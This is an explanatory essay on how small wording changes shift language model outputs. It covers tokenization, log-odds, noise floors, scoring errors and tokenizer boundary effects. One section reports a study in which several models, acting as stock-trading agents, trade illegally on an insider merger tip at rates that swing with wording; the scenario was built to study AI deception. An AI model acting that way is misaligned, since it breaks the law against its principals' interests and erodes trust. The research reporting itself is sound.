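# How minor wording changes redirect language model behavior

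## How a prompt becomes behavior, and what counts as a small edit

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and generates a continuation, such as an answer, some code, or a request to run a tool. Its output depends on the exact wording of the prompt. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not. Other small edits do change the meaning, and the two kinds of edit can be hard to tell apart.

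Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how changing one verb in a rule affected twelve models. Each model played a company chatbot choosing among five sellers of printer toner. In one version of the rule, state environmental regulation "requires" purchases over $1,000 to go to vendors with a certain environmental certificate. Other versions replaced "requires" with "expects" or "recommends". The two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the three uncertified ones charged $2,800 to $3,100 and had better reviews and faster delivery. When the prompt didn't mention a fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified vendor in 100% of trials with "requires", 100% with "expects" and 8% with "recommends", with 25 trials for each wording. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B chose a certified vendor every time under all three verbs.

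Changing one verb shifted one model's choices by 92 points and had no effect on another's, and it is not clear which model's behavior better matches the rule's meaning. Explaining either result requires knowing how a model gets from the prompt to a choice.

### From text to the next token

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into *tokens*, often words or parts of words, and replaces each with an integer, its place in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these integers rather than letters. Common words stay whole and rare ones break into pieces. Byte pair encoding, a widely used method, builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair until it reaches a target size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which becomes "high" and "est". A token usually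 includes the space in front of it, so "requires" has one integer with a leading space and another without. Token boundaries can mislead a model about what the text contains.

Next the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and adds information about the token's position. At this point "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. The layers that follow add context, and each has two parts.

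The first part consists of *attention heads*, which carry information from one position to another. At each position a head computes a query vector and compares it, by a dot product, with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. In matrix form:

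Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. Different heads learn different relations. An *induction head*, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, so a name that followed "Dr." once becomes more likely after the next "Dr.". The second part of the layer, a *feed-forward network*, works on each position separately and refines the heads' output there.

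Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its result to a running total, the *residual stream*:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1))

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and F is that layer's computation. The final vector at any position is therefore the starting vector plus the contribution of every layer. A mask also keeps each position from attending to later ones. Changing a word thus leaves everything the model computed before that word untouched, and can alter everything after it.

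To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an output matrix. This produces a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) treat the whole model as a function from a prompt to the log probability of a particular next token. They define prompt sensitivity as the difference between the function's values for two prompts with the same meaning.

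Software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and low values favor the most likely token. Because of the draw, the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. The size of that variation is the *noise floor*, and a difference between two wordings is little evidence that the wording mattered unless it exceeds the noise floor.

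### Log-odds

Since layers work by adding, it helps to measure their influence on a scale where influences add. Probability is a poor scale for this because it runs out at 0 and 1. The *log-odds* of an outcome with probability p are

x = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the *sigmoid* function converts back:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are serious candidates. Softmax then gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are their logits, so a − b is the log-odds of A.

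Suppose an edit adds 2 to the log-odds of some outcome, which multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. If the outcome started at 1%, its log-odds rise from −4.6 to −2.6, which is a probability of 7%. The same increase takes an outcome from 12% to 50%, or from 50% to 88%. An outcome already at 99% rises only to 99.9%, a change too small to notice. The same increase in log-odds therefore changes the probability most when the model was close to undecided, so a large change in behavior doesn't necessarily mean that the edit changed much inside the model.

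An experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows something like this curve. The researchers interrupted a model's written reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence stating that its second-choice move was correct. This switched the model's top choice in 100% of cases when it had given its preferred move a probability below 0.7, in 90% of cases between 0.85 and 0.95, and in 62.5% at 0.95 or above. Higher confidence made the choice harder to change, but the sentence could still overturn a 95% preference, which required shifting the log-odds between the two moves by about 3.

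The sigmoid curve does not explain all of the results. Okamoto and colleagues also varied the word for the financial penalty and found the largest effects where the decision was closest. When the prompt described a medium-sized penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule in 64% of trials if the word was "fine" and in 28% if it was "charge", a drop of about 1.5 in log-odds. With a large penalty, the same drop would have taken the model from 92% to about 72%, but it fell only to 91%. The change of word probably shifted the log-odds less when the penalty was large, though there were only 25 trials per wording, and a single sigmoid can only approximate a purchase recommendation, which is the product of many tokens rather than one.

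### Where system prompts and skill files sit

A chatbot's user sees only part of the prompt. The user's message comes after a *system prompt*, in which a developer sets out the assistant's role and rules, such as the purchasing rule above. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the prompt is put together for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The prompt is a list of items, each with one of four roles. In decreasing order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server puts the system message first, then descriptions of the available tools, then the model's standing instructions. The rules on file and network access come next, followed by any instructions from the user's own files, a note on the current folder, and finally the user's request.

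The system prompt, user messages, and text from tools reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each item begins and whose it is, but the attention computation handles system prompt tokens like any others. Models have to be trained to follow the *instruction hierarchy*, the rule that system instructions should outrank user instructions, which should outrank text from tools.

Codex is also an *agent*: a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts over many steps. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the prompt. The model responds either with a final message or with a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists files. In the second case the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. As Bolin points out, the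 old prompt remains an exact prefix of the new one, so a word in the system prompt stands in front of every later decision in that loop. (In very long sessions Codex eventually replaces the history with a shorter version.)

A *skill file* is a text file named SKILL.md that holds a name, a description and instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. It enters the prompt in stages. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup. It reads the body only if it judges the skill relevant, and any further files only as needed. A sample description in Anthropic's documentation ends with a list of when to use the skill, including when the user mentions "PDFs, forms, or document extraction". Editing that list can change whether the agent reads the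 body, and edits to the body have no effect until it does.

### Tools for looking inside

Besides comparing outputs, researchers can record the vectors in the residual stream, called activations. If they have the model's weights, they can also change these activations.

The *logit lens* applies the model's output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, which gives a provisional prediction at that depth. Comparing these predictions across layers shows how an answer develops. In early layers the prediction is often gibberish, because the vectors are not yet in the format the output matrix decodes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist.

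A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether the text describes a hazard. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and passes it through the sigmoid. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in one of its components. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, copy the component's activity from the first run into the second, and measure how much of the first run's output returns. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 after a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and 0.1 after one about the Colosseum. If patching one layer raises the Colosseum probability to 0.7, it has restored three quarters of the difference.

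*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. To find the direction, researchers commonly take the average activation over examples with some property and subtract the average over examples without it. If adding the direction changes behavior as expected, the direction has some causal role, but often the expected change does not occur. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports in its subtitle that such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations", so researchers may be able to read a distinction inside a model without being able to change what the model does with it.

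### Two kinds of edit

A *meaning-preserving edit* changes a prompt's wording or format but not the request. If the request changes, the edit is a *meaning-changing edit*, even if only a few characters differ.

| Edit | Before | After | What a reliable model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | "Answer:" | "Answer:" plus a trailing space | The same |
| Format | "Answer:" | "ANSWER::" | The same |
| Synonym | "Choose the correct option" | "Select the correct option" | The same |
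| Restated limit | "Answer using exactly 8 words" | "Avoid using any number of words other than 8" | The same |
| "not" | "Send the draft to the client" | "Do not send the draft to the client" | The opposite |
| "unless" | "Delete the old logs" | "Delete the old logs unless an audit is open" | Makes the exception |
| "should" for "must" | "You must use a certified vendor" | "You should use a certified vendor" | Depends on what else is at stake |

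The changes to capitals and colons come from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). The restated limit comes from *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

In the first four rows, a large change in the model's output is a fault. The edit doesn't change which output is right, so a difference beyond the noise floor comes from something other than the request. Zhan and colleagues tested this with word counts, which a script can check. Across eleven models, prompts with "exactly" produced the right number of words 49.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% for prompts with "avoid". Some of that gap could arise because "avoid" may sound more lenient, but success also fell after an edit that made the request no more lenient. In nine models, switching to a plain positive sentence with the number at the end ("The total number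 of words in your answer should be exactly" so many) lowered the success rate from 54.9% to 36.7%. It is disputed how typical such gaps are.

A model should change its behavior when an edit adds an instruction, just as it should when the edit involves "not" or "unless". *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill file for organizing notes, whose maintainer added a line requiring the agent to read a certain index file. The researchers gave 16 models a request that needed the index, five times each. None of the 80 answers named the file under the old version of the skill, and 43 (54%) did under the new one. The maintainer wanted this increase, but it is disappointing that the other 37 answers still didn't name the file.

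Verbs of obligation fall in between. When Okamoto and colleagues changed "must use" to "should use", Grok 4.1 Fast still chose a certified vendor 100% of the time if the prompt mentioned no fine, but the rate fell from 100% to 80% if it mentioned a small one. The rate dropped sharply only with "recommends", and a chatbot told to watch costs can reasonably decline a recommendation that nearly doubles the price. Another result makes Grok's behavior look odder. When the prompt said only that a regulation existed and that the legal department wanted people to be aware of it, the model chose a certified vendor 60% of the time, compared with 8% for an outright recommendation. Perhaps "recommends" makes it clear that the rule is optional, while the vaguer notice does not.

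Models may also rely too heavily on the verb. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that replacing "must" and "have to" with words such as "suggest" and "encourage" made models judge sentences obligatory much less often, even where the context made the duty plain. GPT-OSS ignored the difference between "requires" and "recommends", but its rate of certified purchases fell to 0% when the prompt stated outright that following the regulation was not mandatory and mentioned no fine.

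## How large the effects are once noise and scoring errors are removed

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing separators, spacing, capitalization and list styles could shift a model's accuracy on classification tasks by large amounts. Models and testing methods have changed a great deal since then. Part of the early effect came from how researchers scored answers, and some supposed effects of wording are no larger than chance variation. After accounting for both, the average effect is often only a few points, though it is far larger for some models and some decisions.

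### Measures of sensitivity

The simplest measure is the *spread*. Researchers write K versions of a prompt, find the rate r of some outcome under each version, and subtract the lowest rate from the highest:

spread = max(r₁, …, r_K) − min(r₁, …, r_K)

Chance alone produces some spread in results across wordings, and the spread grows with the number of wordings tested. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of choosing an option under each of 36 wordings, and researchers run each wording 300 times. The highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 12 percentage points, even though the wording has no effect.

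The spread also hides what happens to individual inputs. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures that start from single inputs in a classification task. Take an input x that the model must sort into one of m classes, and run it under Q wordings ρ₁, …, ρ_Q of the same instructions. Averaging the probability that the model gives to each class y produces

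p(y | x) = (1/Q) Σᵢ p(y | x, ρᵢ)

*Sensitivity* is the entropy of this average, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

S(x) = − Σ_y p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln m

With two classes and 30 wordings, an input that the model always assigns to the same class has a sensitivity of 0. A split of 27 to 3 gives 0.47, and an even split gives 1. The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the model must answer nearly the same way each time it sees the same wording, since a model that guessed at random would also score close to 1. Errica and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 0.

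*Consistency* compares two inputs, x and x′, whose correct class is the same:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y | p(y | x) − p(y | x′) |

Consistency equals 1 when, across rewordings of the prompt, the model gives each answer in the same proportion for two inputs of the same class. If sensitivity and consistency are both high, rewording causes similar mistakes across the whole class, and a better prompt may fix them. If consistency is low, the model may be unreliable on that class.

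Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 70B sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. The ten questions most sensitive to rewording all asked for dates, which the dataset labels "Number". "When did the Hindenberg crash?" had a sensitivity of 0.67, and the model classified it correctly under 17 of 30 wordings. Errica and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt stating that dates count as numbers. Sensitivity fell to 0.08, and the model was right under 29 wordings. Rewording had mattered so much here because the original prompt didn't make clear which category dates belonged to.

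All of these measures are based only on outputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that a subtle edit can greatly change how parts of the input combine to produce the model's score while the output stays the same.

### Why identical prompts give different outputs

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Outputs can still differ between runs, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The logits for one person's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens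 are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different responses when it was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. Such software is slower. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed it cut the server's throughput by 56%. Even so, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt it.

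The size of this variation depends on the task. *Merlin* (2026) ran ten examples of each task three times at temperature 0 on models from four vendors. Scores for finding a passage in a long text never varied between runs. On a classification task, the score varied for three of the ten examples with Llama, one with GPT-5.1, and none with Gemini or Claude.

Agents have a further source of noise because their surroundings change. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), repeating a run changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of a web agent's tasks, even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The websites had changed between runs, partly because earlier visits left traces on them. If a wording change altered 10% of such an agent's outcomes in a single comparison, that would not be evidence that the wording mattered.

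### Subtracting the noise floor

A rough check for noise is to repeat the same prompt several times and find the standard deviation σ of the score. Single runs of two different wordings then need to differ by more than about 1.96 × σ × √2 to suggest a real effect, where the √2 appears because both scores contain noise. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests object counting in images, found a σ of 0.70 points across current models, so it treated gaps below 1.93 points as no difference.

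A paired comparison is more precise because it uses the same inputs on both sides. For each input i,

Δᵢ = d(original, reworded) − d(original, original run again)

where d is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The average of Δᵢ is the share of changed answers that the rewording adds to the noise floor. Difficult questions, whose answers change easily, affect both terms and largely cancel out. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can replace d with a measure of how far these move, which also registers a fall in confidence from 95% to 85% that leaves the answer unchanged.

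In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models made the right tool calls for 150 requests at temperature 0. They used four versions of each request. One collapsed the spacing, one put the request between neutral labels, and two added a generic line about using the tools. They report that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. However, that ratio compares individual answers under different wordings with average scores across reruns, and averages over 150 requests vary much less than single answers do.

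Their appendix gives the variation in individual answers for reruns too. Since each answer's score can change only by −1, 0 or 1, and the average hardly moves, squaring the standard deviation gives the share of scores that changed:

| Model | Changed between identical runs | Changed between two wordings (median pair) | Average accuracy across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% | 71–73% |
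| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% | 80–82% |

Once noise is subtracted, rewording accounts for 2 to 3 points of changed results in two of the models and roughly none in Llama 3.3 70B. These changes mostly offset one another, because about as many requests went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Researchers can use the same subtraction to test whether a particular word matters more than any other edit would. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% alone isn't good evidence of gender bias. The 14.1% includes run-to-run variation, so it overstates the effect of paraphrasing alone. When the researchers reanalyzed an earlier study of medical advice in this way,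 only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect of gender or style beyond that of paraphrasing. The method did detect clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

### Errors in scoring

Many early tests used scoring methods that can misjudge a model's answer. In *likelihood scoring*, a program checks which of the listed options the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without letting it write a reply. In *rigid matching*, the program searches the reply for a fixed pattern and marks anything else wrong. A new wording may lead the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", which lowers the score even though the answer is right.

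Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring errors explain much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Under likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models on these questions also became far more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A good enough scoring program can replace the language model judge. On math problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

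This is strong evidence about average accuracy, but individual answers varied more. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was right every time or wrong every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, that figure was 52%, so the choice of template changed whether the answer was correct on almost half the questions. Gemma 2 was probably guessing on many of them. These results look more like those of the tool-calling test, where averages held steady while individual results changed, although Hua and colleagues count them as evidence of stability.

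Scoring errors also can't explain results that require no interpretation, such as the word counts that Zhan and colleagues checked with a script, or results where the outcome is an action.

### When the outcome is an action

The Aithos Foundation's *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* uses a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn wrote to study deception by AI systems. The model plays a stock-trading agent at a company facing bankruptcy and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip could save the company but would be illegal.

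Aithos wrote 36 alternative formulations of this dilemma. Some changed only the name of the AI agent, manager, company or stock. Others changed sentence structure and word choice, or punctuation and formatting, and some rewrote the whole scenario. Aithos ran each formulation 300 times at temperature 0.7 on seven models. With 300 runs, the standard error of a rate is at most 2.9 percentage points.

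Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B sometimes broke the law by trading on it. For three of these four, the violation rate was 0% under one formulation and between 70% and 88% under another. Llama's spread was 88.7 points, far more than the 12 or so that chance could produce. When Aithos ran the original scenario six times, with 300 trials each time, the rate varied much less than it did between formulations. Changes to wording and grammar had the largest effects, though they also altered the most text.

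Not all of these edits preserved the meaning. One full rewrite changed a merger announcement that was "coming" to an acquisition due "tomorrow", and a "reliable source" to "a contact". A trader could reasonably take such details into account. The company's name is a better test because it should be irrelevant, but Llama broke the law in 43.0% of trials at "Meridian Partners", 53.0% at "Granite Capital", 77.3% at "WhiteStone Inc" and 88.3% at "Phoenix Asset Management". The difference between Meridian and Phoenix is about 2.3 in log-odds, and it looks large in percentage points partly because Llama's odds of breaking the law were close to even.

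A single scenario can show that effects this large exist, but not how common they are. It also can't show that the models that always refused are insensitive to wording in general, since an edit could shift their log-odds of breaking the law considerably and still leave violations too rare to observe. The scenario may also be unusual because models tended to break the law more often under the original text than under the alternatives. Aithos suggests that they may have learned the behavior from published descriptions of the experiment.

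Tests of other agents have found smaller effects. Rewording the tool-use policy in the system prompt of the forecasting agent *KairosAgent* (2026) changed its accuracy by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three domains. Revising only the prose of skill files barely changes compliance. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), where models play the participants in psychology experiments, paraphrasing the prompt changed scores by at most 8.8 points, while changing the agent's design changed them by more than 32.

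The amount coding agents reason before they act is an intermediate case. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested four phrasings of an instruction to consider several approaches on three models. Every phrasing made every model reason more, whereas control text of the same length left reasoning at 0.96 to 1.05 times the usual amount. But the increase ranged from 3.0 times with a concise phrasing to 6.7 times with a wordy one. The instruction's meaning determined the direction of the change, and its wording strongly affected the size.

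### Similar prompts that ask for different things

Repeated runs can rule out noise, but they can't show that two prompts mean the same thing. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave three models a table of 127 genes and asked for the 20 most likely to differ in activity between two kinds of tissue sample. One prompt told the model to use both effect size and statistical evidence. The other told it to rank mainly by effect size and use the statistical evidence only to break ties. Each prompt ran ten times at temperature 0, and the lists were highly stable from run to run.

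Riasat compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two prompts gave lists with 17 genes in common for GPT-5.2 (an index of 0.74), 3 for Gemini 3 (0.08) and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5 (1.00).

Riasat describes the prompts as semantically equivalent but acknowledges the difference in emphasis. The prompts state different ranking rules, so the lists should differ if the rules pick out different genes. Gemini appears to have responded to this difference, since it returned exactly the top 20 genes by statistical evidence when given a nearly identical version of the balanced prompt. Claude's perfect agreement may mean that it ignored the data as well as the ranking rule, since on another ranking prompt none of the 20 genes it named in each run were in the table.

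Some of the largest recent figures for safety may also partly reflect changes in meaning, not just wording. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), the share of scenarios in which GPT-5.2's tool calls were safe ranged from 16% to 73% across three system prompts, and Claude's ranged from 74% to 95%, but one prompt stressed safety and another encouraged tool use. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that refusal rates for biology requests varied by 6.7 percentage points across framings for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for others. Some variation is appropriate when a framing changes what a request appears to be for.

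### People given reworded instructions

If people also respond differently to reworded instructions, sensitivity to wording is not a defect unique to models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same instructions for rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion behind it. They compared the answers under each original set of instructions with those under nine altered versions. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models.

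People were probably not more sensitive than the models, however. Each human distribution came from ten annotators, while each model distribution came from 100 samples. Two groups of ten people will often differ by chance even if they read identical instructions. Changing one conjunction produced a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32 in people and at most 0.10 in models, but the human shift was not statistically significant. Most of the human figures are close to 0.3, so the noise floor is roughly 0.3. Giving the original instructions to a second group of annotators would have measured it directly. The models' figures varied far more between edits, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.03 for people.

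Some edits did affect people. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels shifted their ratings by a small but statistically significant amount, with a divergence of 0.32, while the five models ranged from 0.18 to 0.48. Replacing the emotion labels with near-synonyms had the largest effect on people, with a divergence of 0.44, and the models ranged from 0.35 to 0.48. This suggests that the new labels didn't mean quite the same thing. Asking for a careful answer significantly changed which emotions people chose but barely affected the models, which had divergences of 0.04 to 0.09.

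## How spaces, spelling and token boundaries change the input

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters, so an edit that a person would barely notice can replace several tokens. This common explanation for prompt sensitivity works well when a prompt stops partway through a token, but much less well for edits in the middle of a long prompt, where most changes to system prompts and skill files occur. When a prompt does stop partway through a token, deleting one letter can make the obvious continuation hundreds of times less likely.

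### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Before training a model, developers run byte pair encoding on a large sample of text. This method merges frequent pairs of characters (strictly, bytes) into tokens. Before any merging, a rule splits the text into chunks, and merges can happen only within a chunk. The split usually comes just before each space, so a word and the space in front of it form one chunk.

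Suppose a tiny sample contains " cat" ten times, " car" six times, " at" three times, and "cat" without a space twice. The most frequent pair is "c" and "a", with 18 occurrences, so the first new token is "ca". The next three merges produce " ca", " cat" and " car". If the merging stops there, the tokenizer cuts similar strings very differently:

| Text | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| " cat" | " cat" | 1 |
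| "cat" | "ca", "t" | 2 |
| " Cat" | " ", "C", "a", "t" | 4 |
| " cta" | " ", "c", "t", "a" | 4 |

Real vocabularies are far larger, so a common word usually has a single token for each of several forms, such as with and without a leading space or capital letter. These tokens have unrelated numbers, and the model has to learn from its training text that they mean the same thing. Misspellings rarely have their own tokens, so the tokenizer splits them into pieces. *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes small edits automatically, lists odd capitals, extra spaces, missing apostrophes and typos among the changes that alter a prompt's tokens.

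The tokenizer encodes new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them, so the same text always produces the same tokens. Other token sequences would spell the same text, and *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that their number grows exponentially with the text's length. These alternatives normally never appear in training.

Whether a string has its own token affects how likely a model is to produce it. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimated that, in models with 850 million parameters, a string would be about 2.7 times less likely if the vocabulary had no token for it. That drop, about 1 in natural log probability, is enough to change the model's choice when two options are close, but not when it strongly favors one.

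### When a prompt ends inside a token

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give an English example from Llama 3.2 1B. Deleting one letter changes the tokens as follows:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| " natural language processing" | " natural", " language", " processing" |
| " natural language processin" | " natural", " language", " process", "in" |

The second line ends in " processin", so a reader expects a "g" next, but the model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. During training, the tokenizer always turned " processing" into a single token, so the sequence " process", "in", "g" never appeared. Separate tokens for " process" and "in" are therefore strong evidence that the word is not "processing". Xu and colleagues call this the *partial token problem*.

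They also compare the probabilities of the complete phrase under the two ways of cutting it:

P(" natural", " language", " processing") = 4.77 × 10⁻⁸

P(" natural", " language", " process", "in", "g") = 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵

After " natural language", the text " processing" can be a single token or three tokens, " process", "in" and "g". The single token is about 30 million times as probable as the three-token sequence. It has a probability of 0.788, while " process" followed by "in" has a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, about 58,000 times lower. The low probability of "g" after those tokens contributes the remaining factor of about 500. Only this last factor matters to someone who has already typed "processin", because the model takes the prompt as given.

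In general, a prompt is safe if cutting it off from its continuation leaves the tokens unchanged:

encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) = encode(prompt + continuation)

Here "encode" turns text into tokens and "+" joins two sequences. English prompts usually meet this condition. A token can begin with a space but doesn't extend across the next one, so a prompt that ends with a complete word also ends at a token boundary. A prompt that ends with a space doesn't meet the condition, because that space should be part of the next token.

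A trailing space in the prompt can change a model's test score. *Mind the Gap: A Closer Look at Tokenization* (2025, unrelated to the 2026 safety paper *Mind the GAP*) examined multiple-choice tests with likelihood scoring, in which the prompt ends with "Answer:". Researchers can add a space after the colon and look up the probability of "D", or leave the space out and look up " D". In Llama 3.1 these are tokens 35 and 423. Across 15 open models, leaving the space out of the prompt raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, enough to change which model ranked first. On another test, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The space made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B when the answers were labeled with numbers instead of letters, since its tokenizer separates a digit from the space before it. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before answering, the gain shrank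 from 2.5 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5.

### Chinese, German and code

In some kinds of text, a prompt can end with a complete word and still stop inside a token. Chinese has no spaces between words, and some tokenizers merge 是 ("is") and 一个 ("a") into one token. German joins words into compounds such as "Eigelb" (egg yolk). One tokenizer splits this word into " E", "igel" and "b", so a prompt that ends with " Ei" (egg) stops inside "igel". In code, tokenizers often merge runs of punctuation such as "():".

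Xu and colleagues measured how often this could happen with seven tokenizers. In Chinese, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, and in German 3% to 38% did. In code, 50% to 68% of the positions just after punctuation marks fell inside a token with six of the tokenizers, and 16% to 33% did with Gemma's.

They then tested how much damage a bad boundary does. They gave a model a sentence or a piece of code, asked it to repeat the text exactly, and supplied the beginning of the repetition. In one version, the beginning stopped at a word or punctuation boundary that lay inside a token. In the other, it stopped slightly earlier, at the preceding token boundary. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the main comparison, gave these results:

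| Share of correct continuations | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stops at a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Prompt stops inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| The same, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| The same, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all models and kinds of text, ending the prompt inside a token lowered accuracy by 61 to 96 points. Larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the tokenizer's regularities more thoroughly, and so assign a lower probability to the unseen sequence. Some of the errors were mild, such as an extra space or a different phrase with the same meaning, although an extra or missing character can break a program. The test included only prompts that end inside a token, so the losses apply only to those prompts.

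The remedies in the last two rows of the table work without retraining. *Token healing* removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate from there, accepting only continuations that begin with the removed text. It always removes one token, which is sometimes the wrong number. *ByteSampler* is one of the exact methods, which preserve the probabilities the model assigns to text wherever the prompt stops. It builds a tree of all valid token sequences that cover the prompt and samples from them according to their probabilities. This required only about one extra run of the model per continuation. DeepSeek instead randomly split some punctuation tokens while training its V3 model, but it published no test of whether this helped.

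### Two tokens for one word

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue that duplicate tokens interfere with reasoning even when the prompt doesn't stop early. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and asked open models to replace those words and leave the rest alone. In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes wrote the same word using different tokens. For example, a model might switch between the tokens for "February" with and without a leading space, or write "un", "bel" and "ievable" instead of the single token "unbelievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call these *phantom edits* and believe that the models mistook a new token for a new word. In Gemma 3 4B, 72% of phantom edits replaced one token with another single token, which they attribute largely to words being stored both with and without a leading space.

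Phantom edits may have a simpler explanation. The normal token for a word depends on what comes just before it. For example, it is "February" directly after an opening bracket but " February", with a leading space, after another word. If a model ignores the instruction and copies the word, a difference in brackets or spacing between the two texts would be enough to change the token. Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens responsible for phantom edits, after which these edits fell to about 5% or less and models replaced more words. But blocking the tokens that spell a word pushes the model toward a different word under either explanation, so this result doesn't show which one is right.

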